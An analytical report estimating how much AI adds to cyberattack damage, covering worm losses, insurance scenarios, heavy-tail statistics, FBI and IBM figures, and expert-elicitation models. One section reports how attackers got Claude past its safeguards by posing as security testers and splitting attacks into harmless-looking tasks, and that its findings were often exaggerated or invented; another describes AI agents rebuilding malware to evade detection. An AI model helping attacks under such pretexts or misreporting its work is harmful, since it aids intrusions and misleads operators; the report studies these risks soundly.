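We can also check the $100 billion against the number of infections that the kill switch prevented. Kryptos Logic, the security company that employed the researcher who found it, put them at 14 million to 16 million, including repeat infections of the same machines. If these had been 15 million separate machines, the damage would have been $39 billion at the cost per machine in the Lloyd's scenarios, and $255 billion at NotPetya's cost per machine. A figure of about $100 billion is therefore reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It is also not an estimate of how likely such an attack was.

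That depends partly on whether the world was lucky or the attackers chose to hold back. Halstead and Righetti describe the kill switch as a mistake but acknowledge that nobody knows why it was there, and the attackers may have wanted some control over the spread. NotPetya's limits were clearly deliberate. A worst-case NotPetya would have required an attacker who wanted to damage the whole world, and a government that trades with other countries has reasons not to want that.

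Even a small chance of the worst case greatly raises the baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that each worm had a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage and a 90% chance of causing the damage it actually did. NotPetya's expected damage would be $19 billion instead of $10 billion, and WannaCry's would be $10.9 billion instead of $1 billion. Over 16 years, their combined expected damage would average $1.9 billion a year, compared with $0.7 billion for their actual damage.

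The same worms would do less harm now. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software can detect a worm by its behaviour even if it exploits an unknown flaw. Halstead and Righetti therefore use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for the damage from a major worm attack today. They think the worst cases from 2017 are near the upper end of what is feasible, but note that judging this properly would require classified information.

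### What the insurance scenarios assume

Insurers need to know whether one event could produce more claims than they can pay, so they invent events and estimate the losses. In Bashe, a set of scenarios Lloyd's published in 2019, a criminal group emails a worm to companies. When an employee opens the email, the worm encrypts computers across the company's network and sends itself to everyone in their address books. In the mildest version, it infects 250,000 companies and about 30 million computers, at a cost of $85 billion. In the most severe, it infects 613,000 companies, also wipes their backups, and costs $193 billion.

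About nine-tenths of each total is business lost by the infected companies or by others that trade with them. The rest is ransom payments and the cost of cleaning the machines, at $350 each. The assumed length and severity of the interruptions matter most to the totals and are the hardest to check, because Halstead and Righetti could not establish how Lloyd's had arrived at them.

Lloyd's assumed that a worm could reach at most about 40% of the machines inside a company, and only 10% to 20% in most industries. NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, and WannaCry infected 90% at the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica. The scenarios also depend on employees opening an email, which neither of the real worms needed. But the mildest scenario assumes malware that works on 43% of the world's devices, about twice WannaCry's share.

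Other scenarios produce very different totals because they measure different things. In 2017 Lloyd's estimated that an attack on a major cloud provider could cost $53 billion, with a range of $15 billion to $121 billion. In 2023 it published a scenario in which an attack on a payments system costs the world $3.5 trillion in lost economic output over five years, with a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on the attack's severity. A $100 billion scenario can also require extraordinary physical disruption. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (van der Merwe, 2026) describes one example, a week-long blackout for 100 million Americans.

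Lloyd's calls the Bashe scenarios unlikely but plausible. That may be enough for an insurer checking whether it could survive one, but calculating expected annual damage requires a probability. "Unlikely but plausible" could describe a yearly chance of 1% or 0.1%. For a scenario with $85 billion in damage, the expected annual damage would be $850 million at 1% and $85 million at 0.1%.

### The heavy-tail formula

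One way to estimate the probability is to see how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and assume that the pattern continues. The usual formula is called a Pareto distribution or power law:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^-a

X is the loss from one attack, m is the smallest loss the formula covers, and P(X > x) is the chance that an attack costing at least m costs more than x. A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. If a is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. If a is 1.5, they are about 32 times as rare, and if a is 0.7, they are only about five times as rare.

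Suppose attacks that cost more than $1 billion happen once every two years. This is close to the recent record, with four in the nine years from 2017 to 2025: WannaCry, NotPetya, and the attacks on Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover. Starting the count in 2009 would give about one every four years and double all the intervals in the table.

| Exponent a | Share of $1 billion attacks that exceed $100 billion | Average time between attacks above $100 billion | Average time between attacks above $1 trillion |
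|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 2,000 years | 63,000 years |
| 1 | 1% | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 0.7 | 4% | 50 years | 250 years |

All three rows start from the same number of $1 billion attacks, but attacks above $100 billion are 40 times as frequent in the last row as in the first.

When the exponent a is 1 or less, the formula has an infinite mean, because very large losses become rarer too slowly to offset their size. Real losses are limited by how much the world has to lose, so an analyst has to assume a maximum. The next table shows expected annual damage from attacks above $1 billion, counting any loss beyond the maximum as equal to it.

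| Exponent a | Maximum of $100 billion | Maximum of $1 trillion | Maximum of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1 | $2.8 billion | $4.0 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 0.7 | $5.5 billion | $12.1 billion | $25.2 billion |

With an exponent of 1.5, the maximum has little effect on the expected damage. With an exponent of 0.7, each tenfold increase in the maximum roughly doubles the expected damage, so the estimate depends mostly on a guess about the worst possible attack.

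### What 25 quiet years can tell us

The absence of a $100 billion attack in 25 years of widespread internet use doesn't show that such attacks are extremely unlikely, though people sometimes argue that it does. If such attacks happen at random at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in 25 years is e^(-25r), which is still 5% when r is 0.12. We can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.12 a year, or one attack every eight years. At that rate, expected annual damage would be $12 billion, more than the AI system in the opening example would add.

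Few people would believe a rate that high, but the record is also weak evidence for choosing between the more plausible ones. If a $100 billion attack happened once in 2,000 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 25 years would be 99%. For once in 200 years it would be 88%, and for once in 50 years 61%. It would take about 600 years without such an attack to bring the upper limit down to one in 200 years. The calculation also assumes that the danger has stayed the same since the turn of the century, although companies, hospitals and governments now depend far more on computers.

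### Evidence on the size of the tail

Much of the research on heavy tails uses counts of stolen records, which are easier to find than figures for financial losses. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analysed 956 data losses between 2000 and 2008. For those affecting more than about 70,000 people, it estimated a tail exponent of 0.7 (±0.1), which was stable over time and similar for businesses, universities, governments and medical organisations. With an exponent that low, twice as many breaches would typically expose about 2.7 times as many identities, because a larger set of breaches is more likely to include an enormous one. The total number of exposed identities can therefore grow faster than the number of breaches, even when each breach is no more likely to be large.

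*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) was more reassuring. It examined 2,253 American breaches over ten years and found no increase in their size or frequency. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, fit the data best. It also has a heavy tail, but each further tenfold increase in size reduces the frequency by more than the one before. The model gave a 25.7% chance of another breach of at least 80 million records within three years. In late 2016 Yahoo disclosed two breaches, of 500 million and 1 billion accounts, and in 2017 Equifax disclosed one affecting about 147 million people. One such forecast can't prove a model wrong, but Edwards and colleagues had already noticed that the largest breaches deviated from their curve.

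*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) covers only breaches of more than 50,000 records, in any country. These made up less than a tenth of all breaches but accounted for more than 99% of the stolen records. They occurred at a steady rate of about 76 a year, but the exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, meaning the largest breaches were getting larger. Edwards and colleagues may have missed this because their model also had to fit thousands of small breaches. The study of large breaches is more relevant to estimating catastrophes, although about 40% of the events in its data had no known size.

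Wheatley and colleagues also estimated that no breach could exceed about 200 million records, and expected this maximum to grow by half in five years. They warned that it could be exceeded, since Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion people. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) put the maximum in the tens of billions, after breaches of more than 1 billion records had occurred. An analyst should be equally wary of using past losses to argue that a $100 billion attack is impossible. The 2019 study found that the exponent had settled between 0.3 and 0.4, but that a log-normal curve and a power law with a maximum fitted the data equally well.

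Exponents for stolen records don't apply directly to financial losses, but studies of those losses also find very heavy tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 from studies by Eling and Wirfs and by Eling and Schnell. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports exponents below 1 for losses between 2008 and 2020, across industries and types of incident, and warns that this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

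These exponents come mostly from losses far below $100 billion, and the tail may become thinner further out. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* suggests this, since the share of incidents exceeding a given loss falls from 5% at $10 million to 1.4% at $100 million (an exponent of 0.55), and then to 0.17% at $1 billion (an exponent of 0.92). If $1 billion attacks happen once in two years, a $100 billion attack would happen about every 26 years with the first exponent, every 136 years with the second, and every 270 years with a log-normal curve through the shares at $10 million and $1 billion. The true interval could be longer still, because databases record large losses more reliably than small ones, which makes the tail look heavier than it is.

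The choice of curve also changes how dangerous an AI system appears. Suppose a system tripled the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack. The median respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected about that increase for $10 billion worms if AI made the hardest part of writing them much easier. The system would add about $7.8 billion a year in expected damage if the baseline is one attack in 26 years, but only about $0.7 billion if it is one in 270 years.

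## Finding AI's part in attacks that have already happened

No cyberattack on record has cost $100 billion, so past attacks can't show whether AI has made one that large more likely. Smaller attacks involving AI are common, and several organisations now count them or estimate their cost. Most of these figures include all the damage from attacks in which somebody used AI, but a comparison with existing cybercrime should include only the damage that would not have happened without AI.

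Suppose a fraudster writes to 1,000 people a month and cheats 10 of them out of $10,000 each. He then starts using an AI system, and the next month he writes to 5,000 people and cheats 14 of them out of the same amount. AI played a part in $140,000 of fraud, but he would have stolen $100,000 without it, so it added $40,000. It added less if some of the four extra victims would otherwise have lost the money to somebody else. An investigator who seizes his computer can find out that he used AI, but the computer holds no record of what he would have done without it.

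### The FBI's AI label

The FBI counted AI-related losses for the first time in 2025. It labelled 22,364 complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

The FBI's complaint centre labels a complaint as AI-related if the information in it contains "a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts there review complaints and add details such as the type of crime, but under this definition they don't have to confirm that the criminal used AI. The label therefore depends heavily on what victims noticed and chose to mention.

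This could make the count too low. Someone who recognises a cloned voice may mention AI, while someone who receives a well-written email has no reason to. Only about $6 million of the AI-labelled losses came from the five crimes that the FBI classes as cyber threats, and the 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI reported no losses. Ransomware victims usually can't tell how the criminals wrote the program that locked their screens.

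The count could also be too high. A person who loses money through a website advertising an "AI trading robot" will probably mention AI, even if the robot never existed and the fraudsters wrote every message themselves. Investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-labelled losses, so this kind of error could greatly inflate the total.

| Type of crime | AI-labelled losses | All reported losses | AI-labelled share |
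|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Copyright and counterfeiting | $10.1 million | $26.7 million | 37.9% |
| Data breaches | $4.3 million | $435 million | 1.0% |
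| Ransomware | $0 | $32.3 million | 0% |

A few complaints can easily distort the shares. In the copyright category, only 63 of the 2,386 complaints mentioned AI, yet those 63 account for more than a third of the losses. One or two very large claims could explain this. Some of the 63 may also be complaints that an AI product copied somebody's work, rather than reports of criminals using AI.

The FBI notes that reported losses from investment fraud labelled as involving AI are far below total investment fraud losses, and takes the gap as evidence that many victims don't realise how much AI the scammers use. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the numbers would be the same if scammers had used no AI in most of those frauds.

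The figures also do not show that AI makes each fraud more expensive. The average loss in an AI-labelled complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700, but most of that difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud causes large losses and makes up a larger share of AI-labelled complaints than of complaints overall. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was $145,000 with the label and $118,500 overall. Among all other complaints, it was $14,500 with the label and $13,100 overall.

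An analyst would need three more numbers to work out from the $893 million how much loss AI added: the share of labelled losses that really involved AI, the share of AI-assisted losses that were labelled, and the share of AI-assisted losses that would not have happened without AI. The FBI publishes none of them, so the table uses three sets of invented values.

| Labelled losses that really involved AI | AI-assisted losses that received the label | AI-assisted losses that would not have happened otherwise | Reported losses added by AI |
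|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 5% | $50 million |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | $715 million |
| 70% | 5% | 50% | $6.3 billion |

The last row implies that criminals used AI in about 60% of all reported losses, which is high but not absurd. So the same count could mean that AI added anything from a fraction of 1% to nearly a third of reported losses. It can't yet show a trend either, because the FBI didn't use the label in earlier years. If the 2026 figure is higher, part of the rise may come from victims having heard more about AI.

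### The cost of AI-enabled breaches

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of an AI-enabled malicious breach at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security software, sponsored the study and analysed the results.

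The right way to estimate how much AI adds to the cost of a breach is to compare malicious breaches with AI to malicious breaches without it. The gap of about $1 million between the two averages doesn't measure this, because the $4.99 million average for all breaches includes the AI-enabled ones. If every breach in the study had been malicious, the three-quarters without AI would have averaged about $4.65 million, and the gap would be $1.35 million. But the average for all breaches may also include accidental ones, which could cost less for reasons unrelated to AI.

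Even then, attackers who use AI may choose different victims. IBM reports that 62% of AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, most often financial services and energy. Breaches in financial services cost $6.3 million on average. Suppose a breach costs $6.3 million at a bank and $4.5 million anywhere else, whether or not the attacker uses AI. If five-sixths of AI-enabled breaches hit banks but only a fifth of other breaches do, the AI-enabled breaches will average $6 million and the others $4.86 million. The gap would be more than $1 million even though AI had no effect on the cost of any breach.

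Investigations could also explain the link between attackers' use of AI and more expensive breaches. An organisation that pays for a long investigation is more likely to discover that the attackers used AI, and the investigation adds to the cost of the breach. To separate these explanations, IBM would have to compare victims of similar size, in the same industry, that had investigated their breaches equally thoroughly.

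IBM also reports that AI-enabled breaches rose by 56% in a year, which implies that they made up about 16% of malicious breaches the year before. Most involved deepfakes (faked voices or video) or malware made with AI. Criminals are probably using both more often, but organisations have also become more alert to them, which may explain part of the rise. IBM also found that companies using AI and automation in their security work had breach costs almost $2 million lower. This finding favours IBM's products, and such companies may have been better run and better protected in the first place.

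AI may also raise security spending without causing a breach. In a follow-up study in May 2026, 85% of organisations said they planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models could do. If those plans raised the world's preventive spending by a tenth, they would add about $10 billion a year to the $100 billion in the GovAI estimate. AI would have caused the whole increase, but counts of AI-enabled attacks would leave it out.

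### The espionage campaign of 2025

A company that runs an AI model can see what attackers ask the model to do, which victims and police normally cannot. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

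The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also broke the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as exploiting a flaw or taking particular data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

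That figure measures labour rather than damage. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. In practice the gain would be smaller, because Claude's reports of its findings were often exaggerated and sometimes made up. They included passwords that didn't work, for example, so the operators had to check its results. The group also had the money and organisation to hire people. If human hackers would have broken into the same handful of organisations a few months later, AI made the espionage cheaper and faster but added few stolen secrets. It added many more if the group could never have attempted 30 targets without it.

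Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned whether the attack was as autonomous as the company claimed, and Anthropic gave them little to check. It named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could look for on their own networks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it presents Claude as a tool for defenders. But its account includes unflattering details, including the simple deception that worked on its model. The evidence that the campaign took place and relied heavily on Claude is fairly good, but nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the 80% to 90% estimate.

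### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is more useful here because Anthropic tries to assess uplift, which it defines as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Anthropic considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but doesn't express uplift in money or numbers of victims.

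One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders have long relied on detection to force attackers into slow and expensive rewriting, so automating that work removes a limit on attackers. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the group's method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel wifi. That report supports the claim that the attacks happened, but Anthropic doesn't cite it as evidence of what AI contributed.

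Anthropic also disrupted criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them used a single stolen access token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work in one theft, which lasted about 34 hours and affected more than 40 organisations.

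These times seem very short, but human criminals can also move quickly once they have a working password. To measure how much AI helped, someone would need to know how long the same group took to carry out similar thefts before it had AI. Anthropic itself says that criminals were searching the internet for ways into networks, selling stolen data and extorting victims before AI was available.

The case that AI made an attacker more capable is stronger when the attacker lacked skill or staff. Anthropic argues that individuals attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed several specialists a year earlier. If that is right, most of the damage from those campaigns would not have happened without AI. AI probably accounts for a much smaller share of the damage done by an intelligence service that already employs specialists. An analyst could therefore sort cases by what the attacker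 could do before using AI, instead of by how much work the AI did.

Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. A larger study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, used AI to build tools for attacks, such as malware. But all 832 belonged to people who used Claude and got caught. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't appear in any company's records. The number of bans can also rise because a company gets better at detecting misuse.

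AI could probably add more to future attacks than it did to the 2026 cases. None of those cyberattacks involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, so attackers have so far done their damage with weaker systems than the ones that performed best on AISI's test ranges.

### Why a 20% rise could go unnoticed

If nobody can add up AI's contribution case by case, an analyst might look for it in the total yearly cost of cybercrime. If that cost rose from $500 billion to $600 billion in a year, the analyst would need each year's estimate to be accurate to within about 13% to be 95% confident that it had risen at all. But the 90% range for the $500 billion estimate runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

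This comparison is slightly unfair, because many of the errors would be the same in both years. If all breaches at a business actually cost five times as much as its worst breach, rather than three times, both years' totals are too low by the same proportion and the percentage increase is still right. An analyst who uses the same method each year can measure the change more accurately than the total.

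But the remaining errors are large enough that a 20% rise could go undetected. For example, the three-point rise in harmful outcomes between the last two British business surveys increases the estimated losses of businesses by about 19%. About 940 businesses in the 2025 sample had experienced a breach or attack. If the next sample was similar, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 3.4 percentage points between them, so the surveys aren't precise enough to distinguish that increase from no increase.

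A much larger survey would solve the sampling problem but would not show why losses changed. Losses could have gone up by 20% because more people bought cryptocurrency, or because a police operation against one gang had ended. Lukošiūtė and colleagues therefore recommend watching for changes in how criminals work, which may appear sooner and have fewer possible explanations.

### Better signs of AI's effect

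The first suggested sign of AI's part in attacks is AI-written code in malware. A security company could examine a random sample of new malware each month and record how much of it appears to come from a language model. The sample would not be limited to criminals whom AI companies happen to catch. However, ordinary programmers now use AI for much of their work, so a rising share of AI-written malware might show only that criminals write software like everyone else. Criminals can also edit the code to remove obvious traces of AI.

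A better way to measure the threat would be to count new kinds of malware and time how quickly they return after security products start detecting them. The FBI identified 63 new ransomware variants in 2025. If the number of new variants rose sharply and victims' losses did not, AI would be helping criminals write malware without yet helping them make much money.

Criminals' discussions can show which tools they are trying and what they find difficult, but are a poor guide to how much damage the tools do, since sellers exaggerate and capable groups have little reason to explain their methods to strangers. The prices of criminal services may be a more reliable guide than the number of messages in these discussions. If AI makes it much easier to write convincing scams or break into a company, sellers should have to charge less for those services. A police raid on a major supplier could push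 prices up at the same time, so an analyst would need to follow several services.

Another measure is the time between a software flaw's disclosure and the first known attack that exploits it. Its advantage is that researchers can often date both events without asking victims what they lost. In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya appeared within about two months of the release of the hacking tools they used. Anthropic now lists rushing to exploit newly patched flaws as a method of opportunistic criminals.

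How much damage faster exploitation causes depends on how quickly defenders act. Suppose a hospital installs security updates 30 days after their release. If attackers need 60 days to exploit a flaw, or AI reduces that to 31, the hospital is safe. If AI reduces it to five, the hospital is exposed for 25 days. A steady fall in the time to exploitation might therefore do little damage for years and then a great deal. IBM found that over half of organisations used AI agents to detect or contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage software flaws. The time to exploitation can also fall because attackers' other tools improve, or because researchers notice the first attacks sooner.

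Changes in the number of people doing fraud work are the hardest to interpret. United Nations estimates cited by Lukošiūtė and colleagues suggest that gangs force about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. The gangs will need fewer workers if AI can replace them, but may want more if it makes each one more productive. A change in the number of workers could therefore mean either more fraud or less, and it could result from a government raid rather than AI.

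Measuring the number of workers and the gangs' income together would help. If the workforce fell by a third and income stayed the same, each remaining worker would bring in 50% more on average. The gangs' quotas and the ransoms they demand for releasing people could provide earlier evidence. A gang that expects to replace a worker with software should accept a smaller ransom. Figures on quotas and ransoms come from people who escaped, so they are scarce and may not be typical.

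Lukošiūtė and colleagues propose combining such evidence by type of crime. Researchers would choose a set of common attacks, weight each by its share of total damage, and decide in advance which signs to monitor. A standing panel of security specialists, researchers and economists would then judge from time to time whether AI had raised the damage from any of these attacks by a set amount, such as 20%. The panel's members could still disagree about how much of a change to attribute to AI.

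They could make that judgement easier by comparing crimes that AI should help with and crimes that it should barely affect. Suppose losses from fake calls by relatives rose by 40% while losses from stolen cheques rose by 10%. If both had previously grown at the same rate, the 30-percentage-point difference would be a first estimate of AI's effect. The researchers used the same approach for hospital deaths, where hospitals that nobody attacked served as the comparison, as stolen cheques do here. The approach fails if something else changed for only one of the crimes, such as a new rule requiring banks to delay suspicious transfers.

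## Modelling how much harm AI would add

The record of past attacks doesn't show how much damage AI has added, so some researchers estimate in advance how much it would add. They divide an attack into parts, judge how much AI would change each part, and multiply the results. They can do this even for AI systems that criminals don't have yet.

### The basic equation

The simplest model has four factors:

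yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 criminals each attack 50 companies a year. The table shows what happens if AI lets them make 50% more attempts, raises their success rate by a fifth and increases the damage by a tenth. In the last column, defenders respond by cutting the success rate by a third.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and better defences |
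|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Yearly harm | $100 million | $198 million | $132 million |

None of the three changes looks dramatic on its own, but together they nearly double the harm (1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.98). The defenders' response reduces the increase from 98% to 32%. To cancel the increase, they would have to roughly halve the success rate.

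The equation leaves out the cost of better defences. If the defenders in this example spent an extra $50 million a year on them, AI would cost society $82 million a year instead of $32 million.

Errors in the four numbers also multiply. If each number could be half or twice its true value, the total could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the true figure to 16 times it. Independent errors usually partly cancel out, but the typical error in the total would still be a factor of four.

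### SaferAI's six steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fill in this equation. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project.

The researchers first chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. At one end, an amateur tricks a small company into paying a false invoice. At the other, a leading state's hackers steal missile designs from a weapons manufacturer. Second, they modelled each scenario using the four factors, and divided the chance of success into stages such as getting into a network and spreading through it. They took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Third, they estimated every number for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.

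For the fourth step, they chose benchmarks, or standard tests, to represent an AI system's abilities. They then asked experts how much each number in the model would change if attackers had an AI system that reached a given level on those tests. Finally, a computer simulation repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the range an expert considered plausible and multiplied the values together, which produced a range of possible totals.

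Murray and colleagues included only attacks for which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the average increase across the nine scenarios is probably larger than the increase for cybercrime as a whole.

### Ransomware against small companies

In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group exploits a flaw in the company's internet-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

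To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware from its developers and carry out attacks with it. They assumed about 200 of these were groups of the right size. Of those, 40% would target companies like these, 40% of those that did would both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of that subset would get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups.

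Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. The researchers reached this number by weighing three rough estimates: 150 from the working time an attack takes, 350 from figures on past victims, and 400 from how often a group would need a payment to stay motivated.

An attack has nine stages that can fail. The criminals must get in (60% chance of success), run their own code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), find the important systems (85%), spread to other machines (65%), gather data (90%), keep control of their software (90%), copy the data out (85%) and encrypt the files (80%). Each stage succeeds at least half the time, but only 6.4% of attempts get through all nine.

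A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack. The yearly harm is therefore about $102 million (10 × 200 × 6.4% × roughly $0.8 million).

The number of groups is very uncertain, and Murray and colleagues' range of one to 40 would by itself move the total from about $10 million to about $410 million. The baseline of nearly 13 successful attacks a year per group may be too high. LockBit, a ransomware operation with about 190 affiliates, hit some 2,500 victims in four years, or about three per affiliate per year, and data on other operations suggest up to six. The researchers treated these as figures for one person, although elsewhere they define an affiliate as a group of about ten. If the figures are for groups, the yearly harm is only $24 million to $49 million.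 However, American prosecutors attributed at least four to six attacks a year to each of two individual LockBit members, which supports treating the figures as per person. A mistake here would change the dollar amounts but not the percentage that AI adds.

### From test scores to added damage

The researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. In late 2025 the best models solved about half of the Cybench puzzles but only 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks.

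An expert might have to judge how likely a group would be to get into a company's network if it had an AI system that could solve BountyBench tasks up to a certain difficulty. Neither benchmark helps much with some parts of the attack. Murray and colleagues linked ransom negotiations to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, but a model's skill at cryptography is weak evidence of how well it would bargain. They acknowledge that the size of ransoms may have little connection to performance on either benchmark.

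The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them. They disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more when the hypothetical AI system was more capable.

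This process was too slow to repeat for all nine scenarios, so for the other eight the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts. To check this method, they also applied it to the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

The next table compares the baseline with the simulated experts' most likely values. The $102 million in the bottom row is the researchers' own total, for which they rounded the damage to $0.8 million. The other two totals are the products of the numbers above them, before rounding.

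| | Without useful AI | With the AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly harm | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |

On these figures, the AI of late 2025 multiplies the harm by about two and a half, and AI that solves every task multiplies it by nearly six. Most of the increase from late-2025 AI comes from a higher chance of success. That chance rose at seven of the nine stages, by about 11 percentage points at most, and fell slightly at the other two, but the small gains multiply into a large one. To bring losses back to the baseline, defenders would have to cut the success rate by about 60% in the first case and by more than 80% in the second.

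This calculation is only a rough guide, because multiplying the most likely value of each factor doesn't give the most likely or average total when the possible values are very lopsided. The researchers' own simulation gives a most likely total of $103 million with the AI of late 2025, and a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves every task, the most likely total is $196 million and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The small gap between the $103 million and the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI made almost no difference, because the two numbers come from different calculations.

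The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their average was also higher than at least three-quarters of the outcomes in the simulation, because a few very bad outcomes pulled it up. The human experts therefore considered the AI threat greater than the table suggests, but nine volunteers are too few to establish how much greater.

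### Results for all nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest proportional increase was for false invoices sent by amateurs, because AI can already research victims and write convincing emails.

The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts' explanation was that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues noticed that the language model's ranges were narrower than the baseline's. This removed some of the very high values that had raised the baseline average, so at least part of the fall does not come from AI's effect on attacks.

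No single factor explained the increases. AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made attacks more successful or more damaging, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. AI didn't consistently help amateurs more than professionals. There was no clear sign that AI would let ransomware groups move on to larger companies. There was some sign of a shift toward larger targets in attacks on power companies, where the number of attackers going after large companies grew faster than the number going after small ones.

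Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, without safeguards, and that defences stay the same. Both assumptions make the estimated increase too large, the first for a well-protected model and the second for almost any model. The AI of late 2025 was also well behind the models that completed AISI's hardest range a year later.

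The nine scenarios also do not add up to a world total. The ransomware baseline of $102 million is about 0.02% of the $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime. Multiplying the whole $200 billion in business losses by two and a half would suggest that AI adds $300 billion a year, but that multiplier comes from a calculation about ten criminal groups.

### GovAI's survey about worms

Halstead and Righetti studied a different threat, worms like the two that did so much damage in 2017. They believe the hardest part of making one is developing what they call an elite exploit. This is attack code that spreads without anybody clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control over a machine, and works on widely used software. Most of their respondents agreed, and many rated it at least ten times as hard as the other tasks.

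If that is right, AI that removed this one obstacle could have a large effect. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines. Better security then made such attacks too difficult for individuals, and states have carried out the major ones since. AI could enable individuals to carry them out again.

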